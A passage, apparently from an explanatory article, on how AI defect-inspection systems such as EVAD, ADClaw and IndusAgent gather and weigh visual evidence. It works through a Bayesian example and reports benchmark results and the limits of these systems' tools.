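A new picture of a flagged part can change the probability of a defect in a way that more text about the old picture can't. Suppose light from a low angle reveals a suspicious mark on 70% of defective parts and 5% of sound ones, and that this result is independent of the original flag once the part's true state is known. If the mark appears on a flagged part in the opening section's hypothetical factory, the chance of a defect rises from 19.3% to 77%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 7%. The inspector would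 learn something from either result, but the factory would still have to hold the part because both probabilities exceed its 1% limit.

Some systems gather evidence only from the existing photograph. EVAD enlarges suspicious areas and compares them with a sound part before rechecking its first result. Enlarging a photograph can reveal a defect that the model missed, but not one that the camera didn't record. On the MVTec images, the recheck corrected 38 missed defects and 17 false alarms, but introduced nine new false alarms and five new misses. On another set, VisA, it lowered EVAD's accuracy at detecting whether there was a defect from 82.4% to 80.8%.

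ADClaw writes short programs to check for possible defects. In one example, the first candidate was a missing screw. The programs found all the expected parts, then compared their shapes and identified a broken washer. ADClaw's explanation lists the measurements behind the verdict and where they came from, so an inspector can repeat them. This is much more useful than a general statement that the assembly looks wrong, although the measurements come from the same image.

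Even new measurements need to be interpreted with care. *IndusAgent* (2026) warns that its contrast-enhancing tool can amplify artefacts. Its measuring tool gives distances in pixels without calibrating the camera, so it can't show whether a part is within a tolerance in millimetres.

A system that gathers evidence also has to identify when its evidence is insufficient and choose a test that can detect the suspected defect. For a crack below the surface, it should request a test such as an ultrasonic scan instead of another photograph or visual inspection.
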